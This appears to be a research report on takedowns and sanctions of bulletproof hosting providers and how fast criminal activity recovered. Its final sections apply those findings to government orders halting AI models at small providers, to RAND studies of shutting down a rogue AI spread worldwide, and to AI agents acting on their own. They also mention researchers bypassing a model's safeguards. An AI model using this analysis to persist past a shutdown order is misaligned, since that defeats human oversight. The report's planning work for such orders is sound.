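A year on, Aeza's network was apparently still operating under new names, according to Qurium's investigation *Sanctioned, Still Connected*, as summarised in *Семь бед — один ребрендинг* (Antipov, 2026). The network had grown from 6,400 to 137,000 addresses in four years, but much of that growth may have come before July 2025, so the figures don't show the sanctions' effect. The Serbian company that had received Aeza's addresses belonged to a German politician, according to *Немецкий политик оказался владельцем сербской фирмы, помогавшей Aeza Group обходить санкции* (Antipov,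 2026).

CISA and its partners addressed much of their November 2025 guidance to internet providers, because these can refuse to carry a bulletproof host's traffic. They recommended three main changes:

- Providers should check who their customers are, for instance by asking for a one-cent bank payment. They should also make applicants send them a code, because bulletproof hosts often use phone numbers and email accounts that can only receive messages.
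- The industry should agree on a code of conduct and write it into the contracts under which networks exchange traffic.
- Under that code, providers could block all the malicious address ranges in an AS for a fixed period, such as 90 days. They would then ask for confirmation that the abusive customers had gone, and repeat the block if they hadn't.

The agencies expected some criminals to move to other hosts and saw an advantage in this, because those who can no longer use bulletproof hosts may have to rent from ordinary ones, which answer complaints and comply with the police.

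Blocking address ranges works better against renaming than blocking an AS number, because Stark's address ranges stayed the same while the AS number changed. But WorkTitans could probably have passed the identity checks, since it was a real Dutch company, several years old, with a real director. The guidance also suggests that a provider could show that abusive customers are gone by reporting that another organisation has acquired the address range. Stark's transfers to WorkTitans would have looked like such an acquisition. The scheme is also voluntary, so it depends on the cooperation of companies that have so far waited for an official order.

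### The raid of 18 May 2026

The EU sanctions made it a crime in the Netherlands to supply Stark or the brothers, and a year later Dutch investigators used that ban against the companies that had taken over the network.

On 18 May 2026 the FIOD, the Dutch financial crime agency, searched three businesses in Enschede and Almere and two data centres in Dronten and Schiphol-Rijk. It seized company records, laptops, phones and more than 800 servers. It arrested two men, aged 57 and 39, on suspicion of making economic resources available to sanctioned parties. The agency did not name them, but KrebsOnSecurity (2026) identified them as Zinad and Nesterenko. The Neculiti brothers were not among those arrested.

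Prosecutors suspect that Zinad's company was a front and that Nesterenko kept serving the brothers' network after the sanctions, according to The Record's *Dutch authorities arrest men suspected of providing infrastructure for Russian cyber operations*. Because a charge like this concerns who benefited from a service, prosecutors may not need to prove that the suspects knew about any particular attack, the point on which the main charges against CyberBunker's staff failed.

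Nesterenko denies wrongdoing. He told KrebsOnSecurity that the move to THE.Hosting "was not intended to evade sanctions" and that WorkTitans had received the hardware and the customers before the sanctions appeared. The registry shows address blocks passing to WorkTitans only from 29 May 2025, after the sanctions, but it doesn't record who owns the machines, so it can't confirm or disprove his account. Help Net Security's *Authorities seize 800 servers used for cyberattacks and disinformation* quotes the FIOD as saying the transfer happened "around the same period". If the brothers continued to profit from the business afterwards, the exact date may not matter much.

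What MIRhosting supplied is also disputed. The company said it had provided WorkTitans only with space, power and connectivity, and had no access to the data on the servers. SecurityWeek, citing the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, reports that MIRhosting had owned the servers that Stark used and rented them out. De Volkskrant had also found that MIRhosting's and WorkTitans' networks were the two most used in pro-Russian attacks on Danish government bodies during the week of Denmark's municipal elections in November 2025. MIRhosting replied that it had seen no unusual traffic that week and had received no complaints. It paused its services to WorkTitans while it investigated. By early December 2026, no trial had been publicly reported.

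Unlike McColo's customers, those on the seized servers had no chance to copy their files. THE.Hosting told them that their data could not be recovered.

### Eight days later

The scanning continued on the day of the raid, although ELLIO had expected it to stop. ELLIO's sensors recorded about 20 attacking addresses from THE.Hosting's network on 18 May, 28 on 19 May and 32 on 20 May, which was the normal rate. The scanning was still going on a week later.

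On 26 May ELLIO checked which address blocks the networks were announcing to the rest of the internet.

| What ELLIO checked | Finding on 26 May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Stark's old network, AS44477 | No longer announcing anything |
| THE.Hosting's main network, AS209847 | Still announcing 484 address blocks |
| Ranges ELLIO had seen in use on THE.Hosting's network in the previous 90 days | About a third withdrawn |
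| Withdrawn ranges that had reappeared under another AS number | None |
| UFO Hosting and a second THE.Hosting network | Still connected |

ELLIO concluded that the operation had "shrunk, not relocated". This is the only sign in either case that action against the network made it smaller, and the reduction followed the seizure of hardware.

ELLIO's evidence is thin, however. The company sells data about malicious addresses, and nobody else seems to have published a comparable check. A few dozen addresses a day is a small sample of a network with 484 blocks. ELLIO's sensors also detect scanning, whereas the investigators were interested in denial-of-service attacks and disinformation, so its readings can't show whether attacks on European governments fell. The company believes that at least some of the scanning came from a customer other than NoName057(16).

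Eight days was also too short to rule out a move. Aeza's IP ranges began to change networks 19 days after Aeza was sanctioned, and WorkTitans got its new network number 35 days after Stark was sanctioned.

The scanning probably continued because many of the servers were outside the two Dutch data centres covered by the raid. Recorded Future's August 2025 report placed all of THE.Hosting's address blocks in Latvia, Portugal or Bosnia and Herzegovina. Such labels don't always match where the machines are, but the company evidently sold servers in several countries.

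It is harder to explain how the network stayed connected. According to KrebsOnSecurity, WorkTitans had reached the internet only through MIRhosting, which had paused its services before ELLIO's check. Either the pause did not cover routing, or WorkTitans had found another provider. WorkTitans had prepared to use other providers, since its June 2025 registry entry listed ten networks it might exchange traffic with.

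The disruption in the Netherlands spread to other hosts on 2 June, when the data centre company nLighten cut the power to server racks without warning, according to CNews' *Европа нанесла удар по российским хостинг-провайдерам и VPN* (2026). Several Russian hosts and VPN services went down. CNews links the decision to the raids, so nLighten may have feared an investigation and shut down servers that the FIOD had left in place. ELLIO's check was a week earlier, so it would not have shown any effect on THE.Hosting.

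### Arrests, indictments and the latest seizures

The Dutch arrests coincided with the loss of 800 servers, so the effect of the arrests alone is unknown. Aeza is a clearer case. On 1 April 2025 Russia's security service raided its headquarters, and police arrested two of its founders over BlackSprut, a darknet drug market that Aeza had allegedly hosted. Aeza's servers stayed online, and three months later the company still reacted to US sanctions within a day, so other people must have known how to run it.

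The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Media Land, another Russian bulletproof host, in November 2025. In July 2026 US prosecutors unsealed charges against the company, its sister company ML.Cloud and three Russians over cyberattacks that caused more than $62 million in losses, according to Law360's *'Bulletproof Hosting' Providers Indicted For Aiding Hacks*. The defendants live in St Petersburg, and Сизов (2026), in *США звинувачують російських «куленепробивних» веб-хостерів у кібератаках*, considers their arrest and extradition unlikely. One of them, Alexander Volosovik, is better known as Yalishanda. His service failed in April 2026, but his house arrest in Moscow is a likelier cause than the sanctions, which were five months old by then.

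Western police can't rely on Russian courts, but they can seize servers in their own countries. Dutch police did so in November 2025 against a host called CrazyRDP. In October 2026 the FBI seized virtualine.net, the domain name of Virtualine, a host that had advertised its services for "all illegal/black hat activities", according to *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* (Martin, 2026). Virtualine also traded under at least five other names and leased at least 14 address blocks through Railnet, one of the networks that depended on aurologic. Seizing the domain name takes away the website where Virtualine sold its services but doesn't affect those blocks or the servers that use them.

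A day after the FBI's announcement, *Police seize dozens of servers in Limburg over cybercrime* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported a larger step in the Netherlands, where police had taken dozens of servers belonging to an unnamed bulletproof host from a data centre in Limburg. Any connection with Virtualine is unconfirmed. The police said they now had information on more than 3,000 customers and were looking for them. Their success will depend on how much those customers revealed when they signed up, since most of the cases against CyberBunker's customers failed because the customers were anonymous.

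## What decided how fast activity came back

Only the spam and booter cases have figures for both how far activity fell and how long it took to return. In the table, "unmeasured" means nobody appears to have published a figure.

| Case | Means used | What was removed | Depth of fall | Recovery time | What stayed down | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrivo, 2008 | Upstream provider withdrew | Connection | 8% | 3 days | Unmeasured | Weak: brief company reports |
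| McColo, 2008 | Two upstream providers withdrew | Connection | 41–70%, mostly about 60% or more | 12–20 weeks; not complete after about 6 months at one company | McColo; the older version of Srizbi | Good: several independent counts |
| 3FN, 2009 | US court order | Connection and servers | 15–30% | Under a week to about 4 weeks | 3FN | Fair: the counts disagree |
| Real Host, 2009 | Disconnection | Connection | 38% | 2–3 days | Unmeasured | Weak: brief company reports |
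| Avalanche, 2016 | Police action in 30 countries | Servers and over 800,000 domain names | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Avalanche; operators' control of existing infections | Good on infections, poor on crime |
| MaxiDed, 2018 | Seizure and arrests | Marketplace | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | MaxiDed | Excellent before the seizure, none after |
| Booters, 2018 | Domain seizures and charges | 15 domain names | 32% | 10 weeks | Unmeasured | Good: long series, but one network of decoys |
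| CyberBunker, 2019 | Raid and arrests | All servers | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | CyberBunker | Good on the host, poor on its customers |
| Booters, December 2022 | Domain seizures and arrests | 49 domain names | 13–43% where significant | 6 weeks at most | 23 of 48 booters; most visits to the rest | Best: four sources on attacks, plus web traffic |
| Booters, May 2023 | Domain seizures | 13 domain names | No significant fall | Not applicable | None of the 11 booters | Good, but imprecise |
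| Stark, 2025 | EU sanctions | No servers | Unmeasured | No serious interruption | Some customers | Fair: registry and scanning data |
| Aeza, 2025 | US sanctions | No servers | Unmeasured | New network within 3 weeks | Unmeasured | Fair: registry data |
| Stark's successor, 2026 | Raid and arrests | Over 800 servers | A third of recently used address ranges; no fall in scanning | Unmeasured | Customers' data on seized servers | Weak: one company, eight days |

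Mori and colleagues found that spam at the Tokyo company they studied stayed at about half its peak for more than four months after McColo's disconnection, and was still below its old level in early May 2009. They also found that the main version of Srizbi never returned. The version that came back after two weeks had first appeared in late October, and it spread less widely than the old one.

### A formula for the remaining activity

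Let the level of activity before a takedown be 1. Let *s* be the share that depended on the host, and *r* the part of that share that customers have since re-established elsewhere. Then:

activity remaining = 1 − s + s × r

If disconnecting McColo cut off 65% of spam (*s* = 0.65), then 35% remained immediately afterward, when *r*, the share of the loss that had been restored, was zero. Martin reported that MessageLabs put spam at about two thirds of its old level two weeks later. Solving 0.67 = 0.35 + 0.65*r* gives an *r* of 0.49, so by then the botnets' operators had re-established about half of what they had lost.

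That result depends heavily on whose spam counts are used. IronPort's figure of less than half the old level implies an *r* below 0.23. WHTop's *Spam Still On The Skids* (2008) gives IronPort's daily counts as 35 billion messages, down from about 160 billion, or 22% of the old level. With an *s* of 0.65, the formula can't produce a result that low. Either McColo accounted for at least 78% of the spam IronPort saw, or other senders also sent less spam that day.

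Marshal8e6's figures suggest that 3FN accounted for about 15% of spam (*s* ≈ 0.15). If none of that spam had resumed elsewhere, 85% of the original total would have remained, and if half had resumed, 92.5%. Marshal8e6's Phil Hay said that spam could swing by 15% in a day, according to SC Magazine's *Pricewert shutdown brought only short-lived drop in spam*. Total spam was therefore a poor measure of how 3FN's customers were doing.

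Recovery also looks faster when a takedown removes a smaller share of spam. Suppose spam counts as recovered once it is within 5% of its old level. If a takedown cuts spam by 65%, the host's customers must restore 92% of what they lost, but if it cuts spam by 15%, they need to restore only 67%. This is part of why spam took months to recover after the McColo takedown but only weeks after 3FN's.

Google's figures suggest that spam recovered more slowly after the 3FN closure than after McColo's. Spam fell 30% when 3FN closed, and four weeks later a Google manager said it was about halfway back, according to SC Magazine's *Spam increased in Q2 despite 3FN takedown*. McColo's customers had recovered about half their lost volume in two weeks, by MessageLabs' count. Marshal8e6, however, saw total spam return to normal within a week of the 3FN order. Cutwail, which began returning within hours,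 is better evidence that operators had become faster.

The formula ignores growth and substitution by rivals. If other spammers send more, the total rises and *r* appears larger than it is. The Tokyo company's figures show the size of this error, because Mori and colleagues could identify Srizbi's messages:

| | April 2008 | March 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| All spam received | 20.1 million | 13.5 million |
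| From Srizbi | 7.5 million | 0.25 million |
| From other senders | 12.6 million | 13.3 million |

Srizbi had regained only 3% of its earlier volume, probably partly because of Microsoft's clean-up in February. A calculation using only the two totals and Srizbi's original share would have given 13%.

Growth in activity that didn't depend on the host can restore the total even if the host's customers don't recover. Google measured spam growing by an average of 1.2% a day in early 2009. If the 35% of spam that didn't depend on McColo had grown at that rate, it would have reached the old total in 88 days. That share probably grew more slowly, since Google's rate also includes the botnets that were recovering.

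### Concentration on one host

McColo and 3FN are the best pair for testing whether concentration matters. Both had their servers in San Jose, they closed seven months apart, and several companies counted spam each time. More of the big botnets depended on McColo, and spam fell much further after it closed.

Concentration doesn't explain as well how long the fall in spam lasted. Spam fell further after Real Host was disconnected than after 3FN was, but it recovered in two or three days. The fall was also larger than Virus Bulletin's estimate of Cutwail's share can explain. Virus Bulletin attributed 15 to 20% of the world's spam to Cutwail, the botnet that Real Host was thought to control, so losing Cutwail should have reduced spam by no more than that. Real Host may have controlled other botnets too, or the estimate may have been too low. MessageLabs had put Cutwail's share at 45.8% in June.

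Concentration may also prolong a takedown's effect. After the booter seizures, attacks stayed down for longer in 2018, when two of the three largest booters closed, than in 2022, when the two largest survived. But this difference disappears if Vu and colleagues are right about how long the 2018 recovery took.

### Warning and preparation

Bad publicity gave Atrivo's customers weeks to leave, and spam recovered in three days. McColo's customers had little or no warning, and spam took months to recover. This is consistent with advance warning speeding up recovery, but Atrivo also accounted for far less spam, so its loss was easier to make up.

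Two other comparisons count against the idea that advance warning decided how fast activity came back. Stark had warning of sanctions from a leaked document and Aeza apparently did not, yet both kept operating. The FTC kept its case against 3FN secret until the judge had signed the order, but the Cutwail botnet still started to return within hours.

General preparation seems to matter more than advance warning of a particular takedown. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) reports that one booter seized in December 2018 came back on a previously unused domain name registered that June. Three days after the seizure, the new site was among the million most visited, and the researchers' old login still worked. Many of the booters seized in 2022 came back without their customer records, and most of their visitors stayed away.

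Practice helps too. The nine booters seized in both rounds typically had a site working within an hour of registering a new domain name in May 2023, compared with eight hours for all returning booters in the first round. The samples are small, and Vu and colleagues did not test the difference statistically.

### Names and infected machines

For botnets, taking control of domain names delayed recovery. The Register reported that FireEye held off Srizbi's operators this way for two weeks, until the company could no longer afford the names. The authorities who took down Avalanche did the same for more than three years. The two cases differ in many other ways, but in both the method worked for as long as someone kept control of the names.

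Srizbi's operators recovered after losing their servers, but not after Microsoft removed the malware from infected computers.

An infected machine can contact only the addresses and domain names that its software gives it, so a defender who controls all of them can cut it off completely. Seizing domain names did much less to the booters' operators, who could announce a new address on Telegram.

Disabling individual botnets did little to reduce total spam. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) described "diminishing returns" from taking down hosts, which had led the security industry to target botnets directly. A campaign in late 2009 crippled Mega-D, which had infected more than 250,000 computers, and others followed against Waledac, Mariposa and Zeus. Spam in the first quarter of 2010 was 12% lower than in the previous quarter but 6% higher than a year earlier. Google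 concluded that spammers who lost one botnet bought, rented or built another.

### Arrests

No pair of cases in the table isolates the effect of arrests. Police usually arrest people at the same time as they seize servers or domain names, as they did with Avalanche, MaxiDed and CyberBunker, and nobody measured the recovery in those cases.

Only the first of the two recent rounds of booter seizures reduced attacks. Arrests may explain the difference, since Vu and colleagues report them alongside the first round but not the second. But the second round was also much smaller, and it mostly hit operators who had already shown they could come back.

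Two Russian hosts outside the table provide some evidence about the effect of arrests. Aeza stayed online after police arrested its founders. Yalishanda's service failed around the time its operator was put under house arrest, but about half of its customers' domains were still active on its servers two months later. Vu and colleagues suggest that arresting individuals in a market like this can simply help their competitors. That is plausible, but these cases are too few and too different to establish it.

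### Substitute hosts

Criminals had other hosts to move to in every case with evidence. This helps explain why total activity kept recovering, but not why it recovered faster in some cases than in others. Testing this explanation would require a takedown when replacement hosts were scarce, and the table contains none.

There were many replacement providers. SC Magazine reported that Symantec saw 379 malicious domains move to other providers after 3FN closed. Noroozian and colleagues found that one of MaxiDed's main merchants never ran short of servers, even for the riskiest uses, and moved between lawful hosts over time. Booter operators also changed suppliers. US companies had registered 88% of the domains seized in December 2022, compared with 69% of the 13 seized the following May.

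New competitors can fill a gap even if the old customers give up. After the closure of 3FN, Google called the dip in spam "an open invitation for opportunistic spammers", according to CircleID. Similarly, Intel 471 said in August 2026 that the fall of several dominant bulletproof hosts had brought in newcomers and split up the market.

A replacement host's willingness to keep a botnet's servers online may matter as much as its availability. Srizbi's new host in Estonia removed the botnet's servers within about 13 hours, whereas Real Host apparently kept Cutwail's servers until Real Host itself was disconnected. These two cases suggest, though only weakly, that recovery is slower when the replacement host cooperates with defenders.

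### Address brokers and upstream providers

Spamhaus wants to make it harder to find a good replacement for a host that has been taken down. Arnold (2026), in *Bulletproof Hosting*, argues that acting against one host at a time only treats the symptoms. A new host can easily set up a company and get an AS number, but it also needs IPv4 addresses and an upstream provider to connect it to the internet. Registries have long waiting lists for IPv4 addresses, so most new hosts must use a broker. Brokers and upstream providers are therefore better targets, because they are limited in number and a host can't easily operate without them.

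Spamhaus pressures these companies by blocklisting their own networks if they repeatedly serve bulletproof hosts or ignore complaints. Arnold says that even the most stubborn companies eventually drop these customers, and that criminals have warned each other to avoid certain suppliers after such listings. The remaining bulletproof hosts then gather at fewer companies, where investigators can find them more easily.

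Some of the earlier cases support this. McColo went offline when two companies stopped serving it, and the Dutch host whose files police seized acted on most of Spamhaus's spam complaints. CyberBunker also depended on few suppliers. Kopp and colleagues list only three upstream networks for all its address blocks.

But none of the three appears to have dropped CyberBunker before the raid. Providers can also openly resist pressure. Dark Reading's *Who Supplies CyberBunker* traced some of the host's addresses to a network registered to A2B Internet, a Dutch provider that had accused Spamhaus of "blackmail". Aurologic, which carried Aeza's traffic, wanted a formal request from the authorities before it would act.

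Arnold concedes that the work is slow and never-ending, and describes several ways suppliers get around it. Some brokers lease blocklisted addresses to unsuspecting lawful customers, apparently to force Spamhaus to remove the listing. Other suppliers protect their main brand by serving bulletproof hosts through a decoy internet provider. Arnold takes these tricks as a sign that the pressure works, but they also show that suppliers can keep the business without facing the full consequences.

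The number of possible suppliers depends on the kind of host. A host with its own network needs address space and an upstream provider, so Spamhaus has a limited set of companies to pursue. MaxiDed needed only merchants with ordinary customer accounts at lawful hosts. To reach 80% of the servers MaxiDed sold that allowed abuse, Spamhaus would have had to persuade 57 of those hosts to screen their retail customers better, and the merchants could still have moved to other hosts.

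Arnold does not report how long suppliers take to drop a bulletproof host or how long the host then takes to find a new supplier. Without these figures, we cannot tell whether this pressure slows recovery by days or months.

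## What the record implies for halting AI served by small providers

If a government issued an emergency order to stop one AI model, or all large ones, some of the copies might be running at small providers. Like the court order against 3FN, the order would apply to the companies that supply the computing, and its effect would depend on where their customers went next. None of the takedowns compared above involved a host that served AI models, so their lessons apply to AI only by inference.

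Whether an order to halt a model succeeds depends most on who holds the model's weights, its trained parameters. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and serves the model directly or through a few large clouds. Once a developer publishes the weights, as with an open-weight model, any host with enough GPUs can serve it.

### A closed model, switched off the same day

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It also gave selected partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and applied even to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended them for everyone.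 Its other models stayed online.

The suspension also reached companies that resold access. Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services lost Fable 5, and Vercel, which routes its customers' requests to many models, suspended it for all users, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and have it find software flaws. On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, more than 100 of them according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the order.

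No takedown of a host worked as completely as the order to Anthropic. Only Anthropic controlled the weights, so once it complied, nobody else could bring the models back. It complied even though it publicly disagreed with the order and the law behind the order was unsettled. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the United States has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for using it.

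The order did less to remove the ability that had worried the government. Anthropic tested other models and found that several, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. It also found that every model it tested could reproduce the one working attack demonstration Fable 5 had written. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the order was unnecessary, but if its findings were right, users could have switched to another model without breaking any rule.

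### How close open-weight models are

Users lose less in such a switch as open-weight models improve. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had reached. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

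Other measures show a wider gap. Epoch AI, a research group, used an index that combines many tests and found that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests more easily, so the shorter estimates may understate the gap.

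If an order stopped every closed model and no open ones, the best AI available to the public would be set back by three to ten months. This estimate is inferred from these test scores, which don't cover every dangerous ability. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before releasing it.

Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Moonshot could still shut down its own service, but it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

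Running the model takes a lot of hardware. Maier gives its predecessor's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored compactly at half a byte each, they would fill 1,400 gigabytes, which requires 18 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Handling users' requests would take more memory. A small cloud company could afford this, but few people could do it at home. Much smaller open models can run on a single GPU, so an order would have to specify the size above which it covers a model.

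### Why it could be harder than stopping spam

A copied model works as well as the original. At the peak speed McColo's customers reached when retrieving their files, a 1,400-gigabyte model would have taken about 26 hours to copy. But many hosts already have copies of a popular open-weight model before any order arrives, so they don't need to retrieve it. Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models, could remove a model on request, which would prevent new downloads from that site but not affect existing copies.

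Each copy of an open-weight model also runs independently, unlike the infected computers that were controlled through McColo. If one host goes offline, only the use it was serving stops. The closest equivalent to McColo is the developer of a closed model, since all of the model's users depend on that developer.

Demand for AI is also far greater than it ever was for botnets or booters, and most of it is lawful. Fireworks, a host of open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) a day in August 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. Customers of such hosts have contracts, technical staff and products that depend on the service, so they would look for a replacement immediately if it were halted.

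Customers of a small AI provider that was shut down would find a replacement more easily than customers of seized booters did. Many AI services accept requests in the same format, so a business can often change provider with little work.

But lawful customers are also more likely to obey. If an order banned a single model, most companies would presumably switch to a permitted one rather than resist. If it banned all large models, they would have no lawful alternative, and the few hosts that ignored the order could charge much more. Spammers, who also had no lawful substitute, kept replacing their servers.

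### Why it could be easier

The main reason for optimism is that the hardware for large AI models is harder to replace. A botnet's operator needed only a few ordinary servers to control it and could always rent more. Large models need racks of expensive GPUs, along with the power and cooling to run them. If most suitable GPUs are already in use, a displaced customer has to outbid somebody else or wait.

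None of the takedowns tested such scarcity, so its effect is a guess. It would also depend on how much the order banned. If a government banned only one model, GPUs would stay in demand to run the others. If it banned all large models, hosts that complied would suddenly have many idle GPUs and be eager to rent them out, and they might unknowingly rent them to customers who meant to run a banned model.

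Most small providers are also ordinary companies whose customers choose them for price, speed and reliability, not for defying the authorities. Ordinary hosts have often acted quickly when told what they were hosting, as they did with most of Avalanche's servers. Hadfield similarly argues in *Building an Off Switch for AI* that existing legal and regulatory tools could turn AI off or at least slow it down.

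Even an ordinary business may not obey an order to halt an AI. The Dutch host whose files investigators seized acted mainly on complaints backed by a real threat. An emergency order would have to come from an authority that small providers recognised, with consequences they believed in. The German company aurologic continued to serve part of Aeza's business after the sanctions on Aeza, and small AI providers outside the United States could respond to an American order in the same way.

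A willing provider might also not know what to switch off. A company that serves a model to the public knows which model it is running, but one that only rents out GPUs may know the customer's name and payment details without knowing what software is on the machines. It could obey an order against all large models by disconnecting every large group of GPUs it rents out, but this would also interrupt lawful research and other work that has nothing to do with language models. The order against 3FN similarly harmed lawful customers.

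The high rate of compliance might not last either. The most determined customers would probably move to whichever providers ignored the order, as criminals did after earlier takedowns. Early compliance would then be a poor predictor of how hard the remaining providers would be to stop.

### GPU marketplaces and MaxiDed

Some small providers rent out GPUs through a marketplace, a website that finds customers for many separate owners and handles the payments. MaxiDed worked much the same way.

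| | MaxiDed | A typical GPU marketplace (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the machines | Merchants who rent them from lawful hosts | Owners of GPUs, including small data centres |
| Does the supplier know about the marketplace? | The merchant does, but the lawful host usually doesn't | Yes |
| Attitude to the authorities | Sells permission to break rules | Ordinary business with a reputation to protect |
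| Effect of losing one supplier | Small, because merchants used 394 hosts | Probably small, unless GPUs are scarce |
| Effect of an order to the platform | None without a seizure | Could stop many rentals at once |

A cooperative marketplace would be very useful to a government, because officials could use one order to reach owners they could not quickly find themselves. A lawful marketplace could presumably suspend its rentals within a day, whereas police took years to close MaxiDed.

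But the owners would still have their GPUs, just as MaxiDed's merchants kept their accounts with lawful hosts. They could offer the GPUs through another site or directly to customers. An order to the marketplace would therefore work best if it also bound the owners and went to other marketplaces at the same time.

When a reseller rents GPUs from a large cloud and sublets them, the cloud can switch the machines off but may not know who is using them or why. The large clouds could then appear to have stopped serving a model while some of their machines were still running it.

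### A 95% cut

Imagine that 200 hosts serve an open-weight model. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Hosts | Number | Share of the model's use | Response to the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large clouds | 10 | 70% | Obey |
| Most small providers | 180 | 25% | Obey |
| Other small providers | 10 | 5% | Keep serving the model |

The spam formula (activity remaining = 1 − *s* + *s* × *r*) also applies here, where *s* is the share of use that the order stops and *r* is the fraction of that share that customers re-establish at other hosts.

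| Situation | *s* | *r* | Use remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the large clouds receive the order, and small providers have no spare GPUs | 0.70 | 0 | 30% |
| Only the large clouds receive it, and small providers can serve 50% more | 0.70 | 0.21 | 45% |
| All hosts receive it, and ten ignore it | 0.95 | 0 | 5% |
| The ten double their capacity | 0.95 | 0.05 | 10% |
| Half of the lost use returns, as spam did within about two weeks of McColo's closure | 0.95 | 0.50 | 53% |

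Small providers make a large difference even though they handle only 30% of the use. If the order leaves them out, at least that 30% continues, and they have room to take on customers from the large clouds.

The outcome in the last row is much less likely for AI than it was for spam. Hosts that ignored the order would need enough GPUs to serve 47.5% of the model's earlier use on top of the 5% they already served, so they would have to grow to more than ten times their original size. Spammers needed so few servers that they faced no such limit. This difference depends on GPUs being scarce and on hosts that obey the order being careful about who rents their idle ones.

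Whether leaving 5% of hosts running is a good result depends on the purpose of the order. If many people are using a model for fraud, and the harm is roughly proportional to use, a 95% cut prevents most of it. If the danger comes from one skilled attacker, or from a copy acting on its own against its operator's wishes, ten remaining hosts may be as bad as 200.

Total use can fall without any fall in harmful use. Suppose that 1% of the model's use is harmful, spread evenly over all the hosts. If every harmful user moves to the ten hosts that ignore the order, and all the lawful customers at the other hosts stop using the model, total use falls by 94% while harmful use stays the same.

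Stopping every copy requires almost perfect obedience. If each of the 200 hosts had a 98% chance of obeying, independently of the others, about four would continue on average, and the chance that all of them stopped would be under 2%. Even at 99.9% each, there would be an 18% chance that at least one continued. Real hosts would not act independently, because those in the same country would tend to obey or refuse together, which makes one uncooperative country more of a problem.

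A short halt can still be worthwhile if someone uses the time. While Fable 5 was suspended in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new filter for it, and every user got the filter when the model came back. The developer of an open-weight model can't update other people's copies this way. But a halt could give software companies time to fix flaws the model had found, and those fixes would protect people even from copies that kept running.

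The June order doesn't provide a realistic value of *r* for open-weight models, because it concerned closed ones. Measuring *r* after an AI host is taken down would require per-model counts of the tokens that other hosts processed before and after the takedown. Counts from a single gateway like Vercel's would have the same weakness as spam counts from a single company, because the customers of either might not be typical.

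### RAND on a global shutdown

Instead of ordering hosts to stop a model, a government could try to cut off the network they all use. RAND, an American research organisation, has studied this for a much more extreme emergency, in which an AI that threatens humanity has spread across the world's computers. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered only methods that the United States might use alone, at short notice and with global reach. One was to shut down the internet, which could be attempted in three ways:

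- **Routes.** The largest networks could stop announcing which addresses they can reach. This is a global version of what McColo's two upstream providers did to one customer. The US government would need control of nearly all these networks at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- **Domain names.** Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the domain name system, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. Vermeer considers this the more manageable option. But other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day, and a capable AI could use numerical addresses instead.
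- **Physical connections.** Workers could disconnect internet exchanges and undersea cables. There are more than 1,000 exchanges and over 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some groups of cables might disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

Vermeer concludes that complete physical disconnection is infeasible and that the other two methods depend on unrealistic assumptions about the limits of a capable AI. All three would do enormous damage to society and would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it by other means, without the internet to coordinate their work.

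This is a strong argument against relying on a global shutdown, but not against orders to hosts. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, and suggests that they would probably be better when the authorities can identify specific targets. An order to small providers is a local measure too, so officials need to know where the large groups of GPUs are before they can tell the owners to switch them off.

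RAND's exercises with current and former officials and analysts showed a similar gap. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how four groups of 11 to 14 people played the president's senior security advisers during a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents acting on their own were responsible and had spread worldwide.

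All four groups wanted to shut down systems that the agents might have taken over, such as vehicles, robots and the controls of power and water plants, but doubted that the United States could do this on a large scale. They lacked a list of vulnerable systems and a way to coordinate quickly with the companies that ran them, some of which would be foreign. They thought isolating possibly compromised data centres was worthwhile whoever was behind the attack.

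An exercise like this shows what experienced people think is missing, but it doesn't show how a real shutdown would go. The scenario also concerned machines that AI could attack or control, rather than hosts serving a model to customers. But the Avalanche operation, which took four years to prepare, supports the point about planning ahead. Officials would not have time for such preparation in an AI emergency, so they would need a current list of providers, with a contact at each, beforehand.

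### Whether the AI Kill Switch Act reaches hosts

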